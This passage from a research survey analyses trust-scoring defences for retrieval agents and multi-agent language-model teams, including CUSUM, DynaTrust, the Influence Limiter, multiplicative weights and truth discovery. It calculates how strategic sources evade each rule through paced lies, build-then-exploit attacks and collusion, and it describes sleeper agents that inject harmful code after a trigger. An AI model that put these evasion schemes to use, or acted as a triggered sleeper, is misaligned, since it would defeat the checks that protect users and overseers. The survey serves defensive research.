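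CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, turns this idea into a formal test. It comes from industrial quality control, and Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, adapts it to sites where people rate one another. The test keeps a running total $S$ for each person and updates it after every rating:

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S + \Lambda)$$

The step $\Lambda$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the rating's probability if the person has turned bad and its probability if they are still honest. Butt assumes that 90% of a person's ratings are positive while they are honest and 70% after they turn bad. A positive rating therefore lowers the total by $\ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25$, and a negative one raises it by $\ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10$. When the total reaches 3, the system raises a permanent alarm, caps the person's score at 0.30 and weights negative ratings more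 heavily from then on.

With these settings, a retrieval agent would raise the alarm on the third straight lie from the source with 200 truths. It would do the same for a source with 20,000 truths, because the total can't go below zero, so a source can't save up credit. This removes the main advantage of a long build-up, which forgetting and harsher penalties only reduce.

A source can still evade the test by telling five truths after each lie, which brings the total back to zero every time, so the alarm never goes off. One in six of its claims would then be false, more than three times the honest source's error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6's response to spaced-out failures in Chen's escape games suggests that language models may share this weakness.

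Tightening the test would catch more of these lies but also flag more honest sources. Even at Butt's settings, an honest source that errs 5% of the time would set off the alarm about once every 2,000 claims, and roughly 9% of such sources would do so within their first 200. Because the alarm is permanent, an agent would eventually flag every honest source it used often enough. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) describes the same trade-off in industrial control systems, between the number of false alarms and the most damage a hidden attack can do.

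Engineers who protect power grids already expect attackers to work around such tests. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) analyses attacks, including on-off attacks, that are designed to escape a CUSUM test or delay its alarm, and adds further tests to counter them.

To stay just below the alarm level, however, an attacker must know both the rule and the current value of the total, which depends on everything the detector has observed, as *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) explains. A website's operator knows which of its claims are false but usually not which ones an agent has checked. Five true claims don't lower the total if the agent never confirms them. If the agent keeps its checks private, a cautious attacker therefore has to lie less often than the settings would allow.

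Change detection also needs a lot of evidence. Butt added simulated attackers to real data from Bitcoin-OTC, a site where traders rate one another. The system scored a random honest trader above a random attacker 75% of the time, compared with 70% for a simple moving average. The median trader had only two ratings. Butt calculates that with so few, even a perfect detector that counts good and bad ratings could reach an F1 score of only 0.45 against strategic attackers. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attackers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A retrieval agent probably faces the same problem with most websites, because it checks only a few of the many it visits.

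*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes change detection for monitoring language-model systems, including those whose retrieval collections change over time. It does not test this framework against a source that is trying to stay hidden.

### Tests on teams of language models

Some defences for teams of language-model agents don't update trust once the work starts. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the system measures each agent's accuracy on warm-up questions and uses the square of that accuracy as a fixed trust weight, so an agent with 80% accuracy gets a weight of 0.64. An attacker that behaves well during the warm-up would keep the same weight however much it lied afterwards.

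Other methods update trust but tolerate a lot of misbehaviour before removing an agent. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) tests a rule that removes an agent if the system has flagged more than 80% of its last 20 messages. The rule caught every attacker in the experiments and removed no honest agents, but those attackers misbehaved persistently. An attacker that knew the rule could misbehave in 16 of every 20 messages without being removed.

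The fullest test of an asymmetric Beta score on language models is *DynaTrust*, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) built for teams of agents that write code together. They made some of the agents sleepers, which worked normally until a preset trigger appeared and then passed harmful instructions or code to their teammates. Ordinary coding tasks outnumbered the triggers five to one.

DynaTrust handles each message in four steps:

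1. A small language model screens it and lets it through if it is clearly harmless.
2. If there is any doubt, a jury of trusted agents votes on it. Each vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score and stated confidence.
3. The system updates the sender's Beta score, and an unsafe message counts far more than a safe one.
4. If the score falls below 0.3, the system cuts the sender off and replaces it with a clean copy.

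Li and colleagues ran this with five language models in each of four software frameworks. They compared it with no defence and with a "zero-trust" rule that cuts an agent off at the first failed check.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Zero-trust | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

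DynaTrust blocked nearly as many attacks as the zero-trust rule, with almost no loss of useful work. Little of that protection came from the trust score. When Li and colleagues turned off trust updates and kept everything else, the system still blocked about 80% of attacks, averaged over the 20 combinations. Updating trust raised this to about 92% and cut false alarms from roughly 7% to 2%. The score may help mainly by letting the system tolerate an honest agent's occasional mistake.

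The sleepers acted when their trigger appeared, and none tracked its own score or tried to keep it above the 0.3 cut-off. Even so, the cut-off can be slow to take effect. In a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the sleeper's score dropped visibly at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered between attacks, and the system didn't cut the agent off until turn 69. An attacker that paced itself could last longer. For instance, if each unsafe message counted ten times as much as a safe one, sending five safe messages for every unsafe one would keep the score above 0.3 indefinitely.

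Nipu and colleagues report a much faster response, but in a purely numerical simulation. Their sleeper's factual reliability fell from 90% to 30% at a fixed moment, and the system withdrew the sleeper's permissions an average of 3.1 steps later. The system checked the sleeper at every step, and the sleeper failed seven checks in ten, which few manipulators would be careless enough to do.

Both systems also get their feedback immediately, which a retrieval agent seldom does. A jury can often recognise a harmful instruction by reading it, but a false drug dose looks like a true one, so the agent has to find other evidence before it can lower a source's score.

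### Why the first lie still works

All of these rules respond to lies that the agent has already noticed, so a faster drop in the score can't undo the first lie. Just before that lie, the source with 200 truths scores at least 0.98 under every rule in the first table and its CUSUM total is zero, so it has practically the same influence on the agent's answer in every case.

Forgetting and the tenfold penalty also don't make a reputation much harder to earn. A new source reaches a reputation of 0.9 after eight correct claims under the plain rule, eight with the tenfold penalty and nine with forgetting. Kang and Wu's rule can slow this down if the designer chooses a large $\eta$, but it then delays honest newcomers just as much.

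Patchy feedback weakens the rules further. If the agent notices only one lie in ten and leaves the rest uncounted, the source can tell about 340 lies with forgetting, 200 with the tenfold penalty or 30 with CUSUM before the rule responds. The problem is worse if the agent counts every claim that nobody has contradicted as true, because the forgetting score of a source that always lies would then stay around 0.88.

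Akavipat and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem but leave it to future work. An attacker who sabotages requests for one item and serves all others honestly can be detected only when somebody asks for that item. For a retrieval agent, the equivalent is a website whose operator lies only about one medicine.

A harsh penalty can still deter a source that expects to need the agent's trust again, but not one that is about to leave or can return under a new name. The agent has to limit the stakes or such a source's influence before the source lies, as the escrow in Basic Trunits does.

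## Can the total damage be limited whatever a source does?

The total damage can be limited if the agent eventually learns the truth and is willing to subtract a source's help from its harm. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes an algorithm that does this, the Influence Limiter, which Resnick and Sami first published in 2007. They designed it for recommender systems, which predict what a person will like from other people's ratings. Forgetting and harsher penalties act only after the agent has noticed a lie, whereas the Influence Limiter restricts beforehand how far each source can move an answer. Its guarantee is a theorem about recommender systems, and the examples below apply it to a retrieval agent by calculation.

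### Influence that a source has to earn

Each source has a balance, $B$, which starts at a small seed. The trust score still helps to decide how far the agent would like to move its answer, but the balance limits how far it may. For a yes-or-no question, the rule works like this:

1. Before taking the source into account, the agent gives the statement a probability $p$ of being true.
2. It works out the probability $q$ that it would give if the source had full influence.
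3. It moves only a share $\beta$ of the way from $p$ to $q$, where $\beta$ is the balance or 1, whichever is smaller.
4. When it learns the truth, $y$ (1 for true and 0 for false), it updates the balance.

In symbols, the answer and the update are

$$\text{answer} = (1-\beta)\,p + \beta q, \qquad B \leftarrow B + \beta\left[(y-p)^2 - (y-q)^2\right].$$

The term in brackets is the agent's squared error without the source minus its squared error with the source fully believed. The balance grows if the source would have improved the answer and shrinks otherwise. When several sources address the same question, the agent takes them one at a time, starting each time from the answer that the previous ones produced.

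Squared error curves upwards, so moving a share $\beta$ of the way towards a wrong answer adds at most $\beta$ times the error that moving all the way would add. The charge to a source's balance is therefore never smaller than the harm, and for the same reason the credit is never larger than the help. The charge can't exceed $\beta$, and $\beta$ can't exceed the balance, so the balance never falls below zero. A source can therefore lose at most its seed plus what it has earned, so its total harm can't exceed its total help by more than the seed.

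Suppose the seed is 0.01, the agent starts every question at 0.5, and it would be certain of the source's claim if the source had full influence.

| Claim | Balance before | Influence | Probability the agent gives to the truth | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st truth | 0.010 | 1% | 0.505 | 0.013 |
| 10th truth | 0.075 | 7% | 0.537 | 0.093 |
| 20th truth | 0.694 | 69% | 0.847 | 0.867 |
| 21st truth | 0.867 | 87% | 0.934 | 1.084 |
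| 1st lie | 1.084 | 100% | 0 | 0.334 |
| 2nd lie | 0.334 | 33% | 0.333 | 0.084 |
| 3rd lie | 0.084 | 8% | 0.458 | 0.021 |

Each truth multiplies the balance by 1.25 until the source reaches full influence after 21 truths. The first lie does as much harm as it would under any other rule, but it uses up most of the balance, so the third hardly changes the answer. In total, the truths reduce the agent's squared error by 1.63 and the lies increase it by 1.00, even if the source lies forever.

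A source that stays honest for longer can still tell more lies afterward. After 200 truths on open questions, the balance would be about 46, enough for 60 fully believed lies. At full influence, a truth adds 0.25 to the balance and a lie subtracts 0.75, so three truths offset one lie. That is fewer than the nine required by the Beta score with a threshold of 0.9, but these truths have to tell the agent something it didn't know.

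| Probability the agent already gave to the truth | Credit for a truth at full influence | Truths needed to reach full influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 463 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | about 46,000 |
| 1 | 0 | never |

Under the Influence Limiter, a source gains the most reputation by correcting the agent's mistakes and none by repeating what the agent already believes. A manipulator can build a reputation under the Beta score by copying facts from an encyclopedia. Under the Influence Limiter, it has to find questions the agent can't already answer and answer them correctly, which takes more work and does the agent some good.

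This makes the order of reading important. If two websites publish the same correct claim, the one the agent considers first gets the credit. Ratings reach a recommender system one after another, but a search may return ten pages at once, so a retrieval agent would have to choose an order. If it went by publication date, a manipulator could backdate its pages. A random order would prevent that, but it would give copyists some of the credit that belongs to the original source.

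### The guarantee and its price

Resnick and Sami call a system $(n, c)$-robust if an attacker with up to $n$ identities can do at most $c$ immediate damage in total across all items. The Influence Limiter achieves this by giving each identity a seed of $c/n$. With $c = 1$ and $n = 100$, each seed is 0.01, as in the example. Under mild technical assumptions, the limit holds for any sequence of true and false ratings and any share of honest raters.

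They also show that a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly. This is useful against careless or vain raters, but it doesn't deter a patient manipulator, who rates honestly at first to gain influence.

Limiting the damage this way makes the agent ignore most of what an honest newcomer tells it. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater, over all its ratings, is at most of order $\log(n/c)$. Because this bound is logarithmic, the agent can protect itself against many more identities with a fairly small increase in lost information. Lowering the seed from 0.01 to 0.000001, to allow for a million identities instead of 100, raises the number of truths needed for full influence from 21 to 62. While it waits, the agent forgoes a reduction in squared error of about 13.9, up from about 3.6.

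An honest source that makes mistakes takes longer to gain influence, and the delay depends on how the agent calculates $q$. Suppose a source is right 85% of the time. If the agent treats each of its claims as certain, a true claim multiplies a small balance by 1.25 and a false one multiplies it by 0.25. The balance then shrinks in the long run, and the source never gains influence, although its claims are much better than guesses. If the agent instead gives each claim a probability of 0.85, the source's trust score, the two factors become 1.23 and 0.53, and the source reaches full influence after roughly 59 claims. An agent that limits influence therefore still needs a good trust score.

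Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any $(n, c)$-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of order $\log(n/c)$ from every honest rater. Their proof uses attackers who guess at random. If an attacker has about a million identities and each guesses the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, one of them will probably get all 20 right by luck. The system can't distinguish that identity from an expert, so if it limits the lucky guesser it must limit the expert too. If the attacker can create unlimited identities, some guesser will match any honest rater's record, however long, and a robust system has to ignore everyone. The guarantee is therefore useful only to the extent that new identities are hard to create.

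*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, seems to escape this result because its recommender limits $M$, the largest number of fake voters on any one item, while tolerating an unlimited number of fake identities over time. The number of bad recommendations grows with $\log M$. The recommender also relies on a pattern the researchers found in data from real sites, where a few very active honest users together vote for most of the good items.

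When a user already gets enough help from trusted voters, DSybil doesn't raise any voter's trust, which leaves a manipulator fewer chances to build a reputation. The Influence Limiter similarly doesn't reward repetition. In experiments with a year of data from Digg, where people voted on news stories, about 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad when each story had up to 10 billion fake voters. The figure fell to about 4% if the user had used the system for a month before the attack.

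However, a Digg reader wants any good story out of many, while a retrieval agent often needs the answer to one particular question, which may be on only one page.

### Cheap help can pay for costly harm

The Influence Limiter weighs a source's help against its harm, so its protection depends on how the agent measures them. With the plain balance, which ignores stakes, a source could earn full influence from 21 facts with stakes of 1, then use it to lie on a question with stakes of 1,000. Multiplied by the stakes, its help would total 1.6 and the harm from its lie 750, but the balance would fall by only 0.75.

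The agent can correct this by measuring error in units of stakes. If $s$ is the stakes of the question, the rule becomes

$$\beta = \min(1,\, B/s), \qquad B \leftarrow B + \beta s\left[(y-p)^2 - (y-q)^2\right].$$

The proof still works, because the charge can't exceed $\beta s$, which can't exceed the balance. The source with 21 small truths would now have about 0.1% influence on the big question and could move the answer only from 0.5 to 0.4995. As with the escrow in Basic Trunits, the limit takes effect before the source lies.

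To gain full influence over that question, a source would need either 4,017 truths with stakes of 1 or 52 truths with stakes of 1,000. Fifty-two isn't many for a manipulator with enough to gain, though each truth would have to give the agent real help on an important question it couldn't already answer. The agent also has to set the stakes before it reads the source. Otherwise a page could present a dangerous question as a minor one and be penalized less for lying.

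Even with weighting, the limit applies only to the sum of a source's help and harm. After 4,017 small truths worth about 1,000 units of help, the source can still tell one fully believed lie that does 750 units of harm. The total help still exceeds the harm, but the person who takes the wrong dose gained nothing from the correct opening hours given to other people. Stakes-weighted balances make sense for harms that later help can make up for, such as wasted time or small sums of money. For irreparable harms, the agent also needs a separate limit on how much one source can affect any one answer.

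A promise about average accuracy has the same gap. Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, study a class of recommenders that combine what they would learn from honest data with what they would learn from manipulated data, and shift weight between the two as a user's own ratings come in. If a fraction $r$ of the data is manipulated and the user has rated $n$ products, then

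$$\text{average distortion} \le \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

Distortion here is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The bound holds even if the manipulators coordinate and know all the honest data. When manipulators supply half the data, accuracy falls by an average of at most 5.9 percentage points over 100 products.

But the total over all products, $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$, doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, and manipulators may be able to concentrate it on the one product they care about, such as a supplement they sell. With half the data manipulated, the bound would allow them to move the prediction for a single product by up to 59 points if they left the rest alone. Yan and Van Roy state that they offer no guarantee for any individual product.

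### Damage that the balance doesn't record

Resnick and Sami count only the immediate change that a rating makes to a prediction. They leave open what to do about ratings that distort later predictions. They consider such ratings a greater threat in recommender systems than in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, because an attacker who knows the recommender's algorithm can easily work out how a rating will affect its predictions.

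Retrieval agents are exposed to this too, since they use what they read earlier to interpret what they read later. Luo and colleagues' attack planted a made-up criterion for comparing products. A page like that might not change the agent's recommendation at first. But once the agent applied the false criterion to honest product pages, its recommendation would get worse, and the Influence Limiter would lower the reputations of the honest pages. The same could happen if an agent saved a false claim in its memory and used it weeks later to answer another question.

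The method also needs up-to-date balances. The agent in the earlier example asks a source 20 questions a day and waits 14 days for feedback on each answer. In that time, a source with a balance of 1.084 could tell 280 fully believed lies and do 210 units of harm, when the limit should have kept the harm to about 1. The agent could prevent this by reserving part of the balance for every unconfirmed claim and letting new claims draw only on the rest. But the source could then make only one fully believed claim at a time, which would heavily restrict honest sources whose claims take months to confirm.

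Often the agent never finds out whether a claim was true, so the balance doesn't change. Random checks can preserve a weaker guarantee. If the agent checks each claim with a probability of one in ten, and the source can't tell which claims it will check, the expected net damage over all claims is at most ten times the seed, because the checked claims are a fair sample of all the claims. This limit no longer holds if the source can predict the checks, because it can then earn credit on the claims that the agent will check and lie on the others.

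The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because it needs the agent's answer, as a probability, with and without each source. For ten sources taken in turn, a language model would have to answer the question eleven times. The agent would also have to mix the answers outside the model, because a model may not follow an instruction to give a page 1% influence. Chu and Huang's results give reason to doubt that it would, since exact probabilities in the prompt fixed some errors and caused others. Long reports are harder still, since the agent would first have to break them into claims that can turn out true or false.

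### Weighting sources by their past errors

The Influence Limiter draws on online learning, the study of algorithms that make one prediction after another and learn from each result. The classic problem in that field is prediction with expert advice. Several experts answer each question, and the algorithm has to combine their answers without knowing who is reliable. Multiplicative weights, the standard method, gives each expert a weight and takes the weighted average of their answers. It then multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1:

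$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,\varepsilon^{e_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,\varepsilon^{e_j}},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if expert $i$ was wrong and 0 if it was right.

Researchers judge such methods by their regret, the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. Low regret means the agent does almost as well as if it had known from the start which source to follow. The usual theorems hold for any sequence of answers, even one an adversary chose, so they seem to give a retrieval agent the guarantee it needs.

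*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) examines this question with two experts. One is honest and is right with a fixed probability $\mu$. The other is malicious. It knows the true answers, sees the full history so far and tries to maximise the agent's loss. An agent that ignored the malicious expert would have an average loss of $1-\mu$, which is 5% if the honest expert is right 95% of the time.

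Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, found that a malicious expert that must fix all its answers in advance can do hardly any more damage than it would by lying every time. If it always lies, its weight falls to almost nothing and the average loss settles at $1-\mu$. Tests that use attackers scripted in this way may therefore make a method look safer than it is.

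A malicious source that adapts can do lasting harm if $\varepsilon$ is constant. In the strategy that Bayraktar and colleagues describe, it lies whenever its weight is at a chosen level and tells the truth whenever its weight is one step lower. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, those levels could be 1/2 and 1/3. When it lies and the honest source contradicts it, its weight falls to 1/3. It then tells the truth until the honest source makes a mistake, which restores its weight to 1/2. It then lies again, and this small build-then-exploit attack repeats forever.

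By their formula, this raises the agent's long-run loss from 5% to about 5.8%. They also prove that no strategy can push the loss above $1-\mu^2$, which is 9.75% here. A harsher penalty makes this attack work better. If each error cuts a source's weight by 90%, the loss rises to 6.9%, because the malicious source tells the truth when the agent gives it little weight. Etesami and colleagues also give an efficient way to compute the attacker's best strategy.

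Bayraktar and colleagues also found a remedy, which is to make the penalty milder over time. In their version, an error cuts a source's weight by about 90% on the first question, 21% on the 100th and 2% on the 10,000th. The agent's regret after $N$ questions is then at most

$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{2}\ln 2} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{8}},$$

which is about 38 after 1,000 questions and 118 after 10,000. As a share of the questions, that is a fall from 3.8% to 1.2%, and in the long run the malicious source adds nothing to the average loss.

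A gentler penalty is the opposite of what forgetting factors and change detection are meant to provide. It works here because the honest source is always present and equally good, so the agent has less and less to learn. It would work badly for a retrieval agent if good websites changed owners or were no longer maintained.

Fixed Share is a variant of multiplicative weights for settings where the best source can change. After each update, the algorithm takes a small fraction of every source's weight and divides the total equally among them. Suppose there are two sources, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the fraction is 2%. Neither source's weight can then fall below 1% of the total, which limits the other's lead. Under plain multiplicative weights, a manipulator that makes no errors while its honest rival makes 100 can then tell 100 lies before their weights are equal again. Under Fixed Share, the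 rival overtakes it after at most six lies.

The sharing also helps a lying source regain weight. If a source's weight has fallen to the minimum of 1% and both sources are then right 79 times in a row, that weight returns to 40%, even though the source gave the agent no information that the other source didn't.

### What low regret leaves out

Unequal stakes weaken these guarantees more than they weaken the Influence Limiter. The standard bounds grow in proportion to the largest loss a single question can cause. If one of 1,000 questions has stakes of 1,000 and the others have stakes of 1, the bound grows from 38 to about 37,500. The stakes total only 1,999, so the theorem no longer rules out any possible loss. The stakes-weighted balance keeps its limit because it reduces a source's influence on an important question before the source answers.

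Regret combines the harm from believing false claims with the loss from ignoring true ones. Resnick and Sami separate the two and limit the harm from false claims first, reasoning that an attacker who can do little damage has no reason to attack. Their limit stays at $c$ however many questions the agent asks, while a typical regret bound grows, though more slowly than the number of questions.

Regret also fails to account for how sources react to the agent. It compares the agent with the best source on the claims the sources actually made, not the claims they would have made if the agent had behaved differently. For example, a source might be honest while its weight is below 90% and lie above that. An agent that capped every weight at 80% could rely on it indefinitely. An agent without a cap would raise the weight past 90% and receive lies, but its regret could still be low if no other source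 did much better on those questions. A stricter measure, policy regret, takes such reactions into account. The problem doesn't arise in Bayraktar and colleagues' model, because the honest source behaves the same way whatever the agent does.

### When agents share their experience

So far the agent has learned only from its own feedback. If many agents pool their reports about websites, as users of the Cairn reputation service do, each can learn much faster, but a manipulator can send false reports. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) explains why running multiplicative weights on the pooled reports would fail. Dishonest users can report bad results for good advice and good results for bad advice. The algorithm would then perform very well as measured by the pooled reports, but that measure would have little to do with the honest users' interests.

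*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a protocol that works even if most users are malicious. In each round, a user can interact with a resource, such as a website, and the protocol recommends whether to do so. The aim is for the honest users to do almost as well as if they had known in advance who was honest and which resources were worth using. Nobody has to define honesty, because the guarantee applies to every group of users who follow the protocol. Groups with different tastes or needs can therefore share one system.

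An earlier version, Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014), sets out how this works and how well. The protocol keeps a table with the probability that each pair of participants should interact, and every entry starts at 1. After each round, an online learning algorithm chooses small adjustments of two kinds. "Cuts" lower the probabilities between groups that seem to do each other no good, and "joins" raise them within groups that benefit. If there are $N$ participants (users and resources together) and $T$ rounds, and no interaction can gain or lose more than $\rho$, then every honest group's total payoff falls short of the ideal by at most about

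$$\rho\,(N T^2)^{1/3}.$$

Christiano also proves that, for any protocol, there are cases in which the honest group falls short by at least about $\rho\sqrt{NT}$, because it takes that much bad experience to identify the dishonest participants statistically.

Dividing both bounds by $N$ gives a shortfall per participant between about $\rho k^{1/2}$ and $\rho k^{2/3}$, where $k$ is the number of rounds per participant. With 1,000 rounds per participant, and ignoring constant factors, the shortfall is $32\rho$ to $100\rho$, or 3% to 10% of the most that the interactions could have gained or lost. The gap between the bounds exists because the proof requires the protocol to change its table slowly. Christiano later reported in his thesis that, in its simplest setting, the extra loss per user is roughly $\sqrt{k\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of manipulative users. This loss grows with $k$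 at the same rate as the lower bound.

The thesis also describes a way to make the protection start sooner. If the system knows which users are connected, for instance through a social network, $\alpha$ can stand for the share of honest users' connections that lead to manipulators. That share is usually far smaller than the share of manipulators among all users, because most people have few manipulators among their friends. If it is 1%, the extra loss on a user's very first decision would be about 0.1 on a scale where the worst outcome is 1. For retrieval agents, connections between the organisations that run them might work the same way, although nobody seems to have tried this.

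According to Christiano's comparison, Resnick and Sami's Influence Limiter suits a user who regularly gets advice from the same sources, while his own method suits a community in which a user seldom meets the same source twice. Christiano's method also allows more damage per fake identity. The Influence Limiter would suit an agent that consults the same few hundred medical websites every day. Christiano's method would suit one that reads a different set of obscure pages for every task, since that agent can learn about those pages only from other users.

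Several of the protocol's features fit retrieval poorly. It only filters proposed interactions, so it can't pick the best of several websites. The 2014 version also assumes verifiable identities and one interaction at a time, and it requires heavy computation. Its bounds are proportional to $\rho$, the largest possible gain or loss, so a few very high-stakes questions weaken them, as they do ordinary regret bounds.

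Christiano's benchmark is the fixed set of resources with the highest total payoff, and that set can also include a traitor. A website that helps 200 times, for a gain of 1 each time, and then does 100 units of harm with a single lie still comes out 100 ahead, so the benchmark would include it. The protocol can account for the lie only if the honest users notice it. An agent that believed a false drug dose and never found out would honestly report that the website had been helpful.

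## Can an agent learn whom to trust from agreement among sources?

An agent can learn whom to trust from agreement if its sources get their information independently, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. If some sources coordinate, however, their agreement leads the agent to trust them more. Nearly all the rules described so far depend on feedback, but a retrieval agent often never learns whether a claim was true. Truth discovery works without feedback by treating agreement as evidence. Most tests of it use databases or crowdsourcing, in which many people label the same items, and few use retrieval systems.

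### Guessing the truths and the weights together

A plain majority vote treats all sources alike. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, give the height of Mount Everest as an example. The most common answer among Google's top results was 29,035 feet, while Wikipedia had 29,029, which they take to be correct. For the better source to win, the agent has to know which source is better, and to know that it needs the true answers. Truth discovery gets round this by guessing both in turn:

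1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, take the answer with the most weight behind it as the provisional truth. If the answers are numbers, take their weighted average.
3. Give each source a new weight based on how closely its answers match the provisional truths.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

One widely used version is CRH, short for Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, give its two steps as

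$$x_i^* = \frac{\sum_u w_u\, x_i^u}{\sum_u w_u}, \qquad w_u = \ln\!\left(\frac{\sum_k \sum_i d(x_i^k, x_i^*)}{\sum_i d(x_i^u, x_i^*)}\right).$$

Here $x_i^u$ is source $u$'s answer to question $i$, $x_i^*$ is the provisional truth, and $d$ is the distance between them, such as the squared difference. The fraction divides the total error of all sources by the error of source $u$. A source with half of the total error gets a weight of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and one with 1% of it gets $\ln 100$, or 4.6.

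Suppose three websites answer three questions. The first gives 10, 20 and 30, the second 11, 19 and 31, and the third 16, 26 and 24. If the agent weights the websites equally, its estimate for the first question is the average, 12.3. The third website's answers are furthest from the averages overall, so it gets the least weight. The weights become 1.96, 1.58 and 0.42, and the estimate falls to 11.0. After another round the weights are 4.37, 3.43 and 0.05, so the third website has almost no effect on the estimate, which is now 10.5.

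Without any feedback, an agent can learn to trust two websites that agree over a third that contradicts them. But it would do the same if the third website were right and the other two relied on the same faulty data.

CRH also sets no upper limit on a weight. On questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no, a source that matches every provisional truth gets infinite weight. Because the formula adds up errors instead of averaging them, a source that answers few questions also gets a high weight unless the designer corrects for it.

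### How a perfect record beats a majority

A gentler rule turns the trust score into a weight:

$$w = \ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = \ln\frac{\text{right}+1}{\text{wrong}+1}.$$

For yes-or-no questions, adding up these weights follows from Bayes' rule, provided that the scores are accurate and the sources err independently.

Suppose five sources have answered nine such questions. Two are colluding and got all nine right. The other three are honest and got seven right each. No two honest sources were wrong on the same question, so the majority was always right, and scoring each source by how often it agreed with the majority gives its actual accuracy. On the tenth question, the colluders tell the same lie and the honest sources tell the truth.

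| Sources | Right on the first nine | Trust score | Weight of each | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two colluders | 9 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Three honest sources | 7 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.94 |

The lie gets a total weight of 4.61 against 2.94 for the truth, so the agent gives it a probability of 84%. A plain majority vote would have chosen the truth, three to two. With the agent's weights, it would take five honest sources of this quality to outvote the two colluders.

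Without feedback, the agent then records the lie as true. In its records, the colluders now have ten right answers out of ten and the honest sources have seven out of ten, so the colluders' next joint lie would win by 4.80 to 2.08. A successful lie therefore increases the agent's trust in the colluders, whereas an agent with feedback would trust them less after each lie it discovered.

The result also depends on the starting weights. If the agent discards its old weights and runs the loop on all ten questions from equal weights, the majority decides the tenth question in the first round. That gives each colluder one error, and the truth stays ahead, 3.30 to 3.22. The colluders can still win by waiting a little longer before they lie. If they first answer 18 questions correctly, and the honest sources get 14 of those right, the lie overtakes the truth in the second round, 4.50 to 3.49.

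A single source can carry out the attack alone. After 200 correct answers, it has a weight of 5.30, enough to outvote four honest sources that are each right seven times in nine.

### Detecting sources that copy

Many truth discovery methods assume that sources don't copy from one another. Web sources often do, so some algorithms estimate the probability that one source copies another and give copied claims less weight. These algorithms look mainly for shared mistakes, as Li and colleagues explain. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources often agree on the truth but rarely make the same mistake.

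Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. If sources get 10% of questions wrong and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, two independent sources make the same mistake on 0.1% of questions, while a source and its copier do so on 10%. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 100, but each shared correct answer multiplies them by only about 1.1, because independent sources are both right on 81% of questions, compared with 90% for a source and its copier.

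Copying from a good source is therefore hard to detect, and so is coordination between sources that have told the truth so far. Nine shared truths multiply the odds of copying by just 2.6. The colluders' first joint lie should expose them if it is recognized as false, but in the example it wins the vote. The algorithm then treats the three honest sources as having made the same mistake, and a copy detector that relies on the same provisional truths would flag them instead of the colluders.

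Li and colleagues describe other clues to copying that depend less on knowing the truth. Some methods compare when sources change their answers, since a copier tends to change its answers after the original does. Another method uses data on who follows and reposts whom on Twitter.

Copy detection can help a lot when nobody is attacking. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) compared 12 algorithms on simulated data and five real datasets. One algorithm, Accu, comes in versions with and without copy detection. The table shows what share of the values Accu accepted as true were actually true.

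| Data | Majority vote | Accu without copy detection | Accu with copy detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight times and gates | 82% | 79% | 91% |
| Authors of books | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Weather forecasts | 63% | 64% | 52% |

On the flight data, copy detection made the difference between losing to a majority vote and clearly beating it. On the weather data it made the results worse, which Waguih and Berti-Équille attribute mainly to the natural similarity of weather figures. Copy detection is also slow. With 10,000 sources and 1,000 questions, the algorithms that look for copying took more than 90 minutes, while most of the others took less than 16 seconds.

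On the five real collections, the best algorithm for each beat a majority vote by only about three percentage points on average. In simulations where 80% of the sources always told the truth, nearly every algorithm was almost perfect. When 80% always lied and each question had only a few competing answers, most algorithms did worse than guessing. They improved as the number of competing answers grew, because the false claims were spread over more answers. A manipulator who controls several sources can remove that advantage by having them all tell the same lie.

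### Truth discovery for retrieval

Hwang and colleagues apply the loop to retrieval in a system called RA-RAG, for Reliability-Aware RAG. Before deployment, it estimates how reliable each source is:

1. A language model writes questions that test claims in the documents. For a page that blames COVID-19 on 5G networks, the question might be what causes COVID-19.
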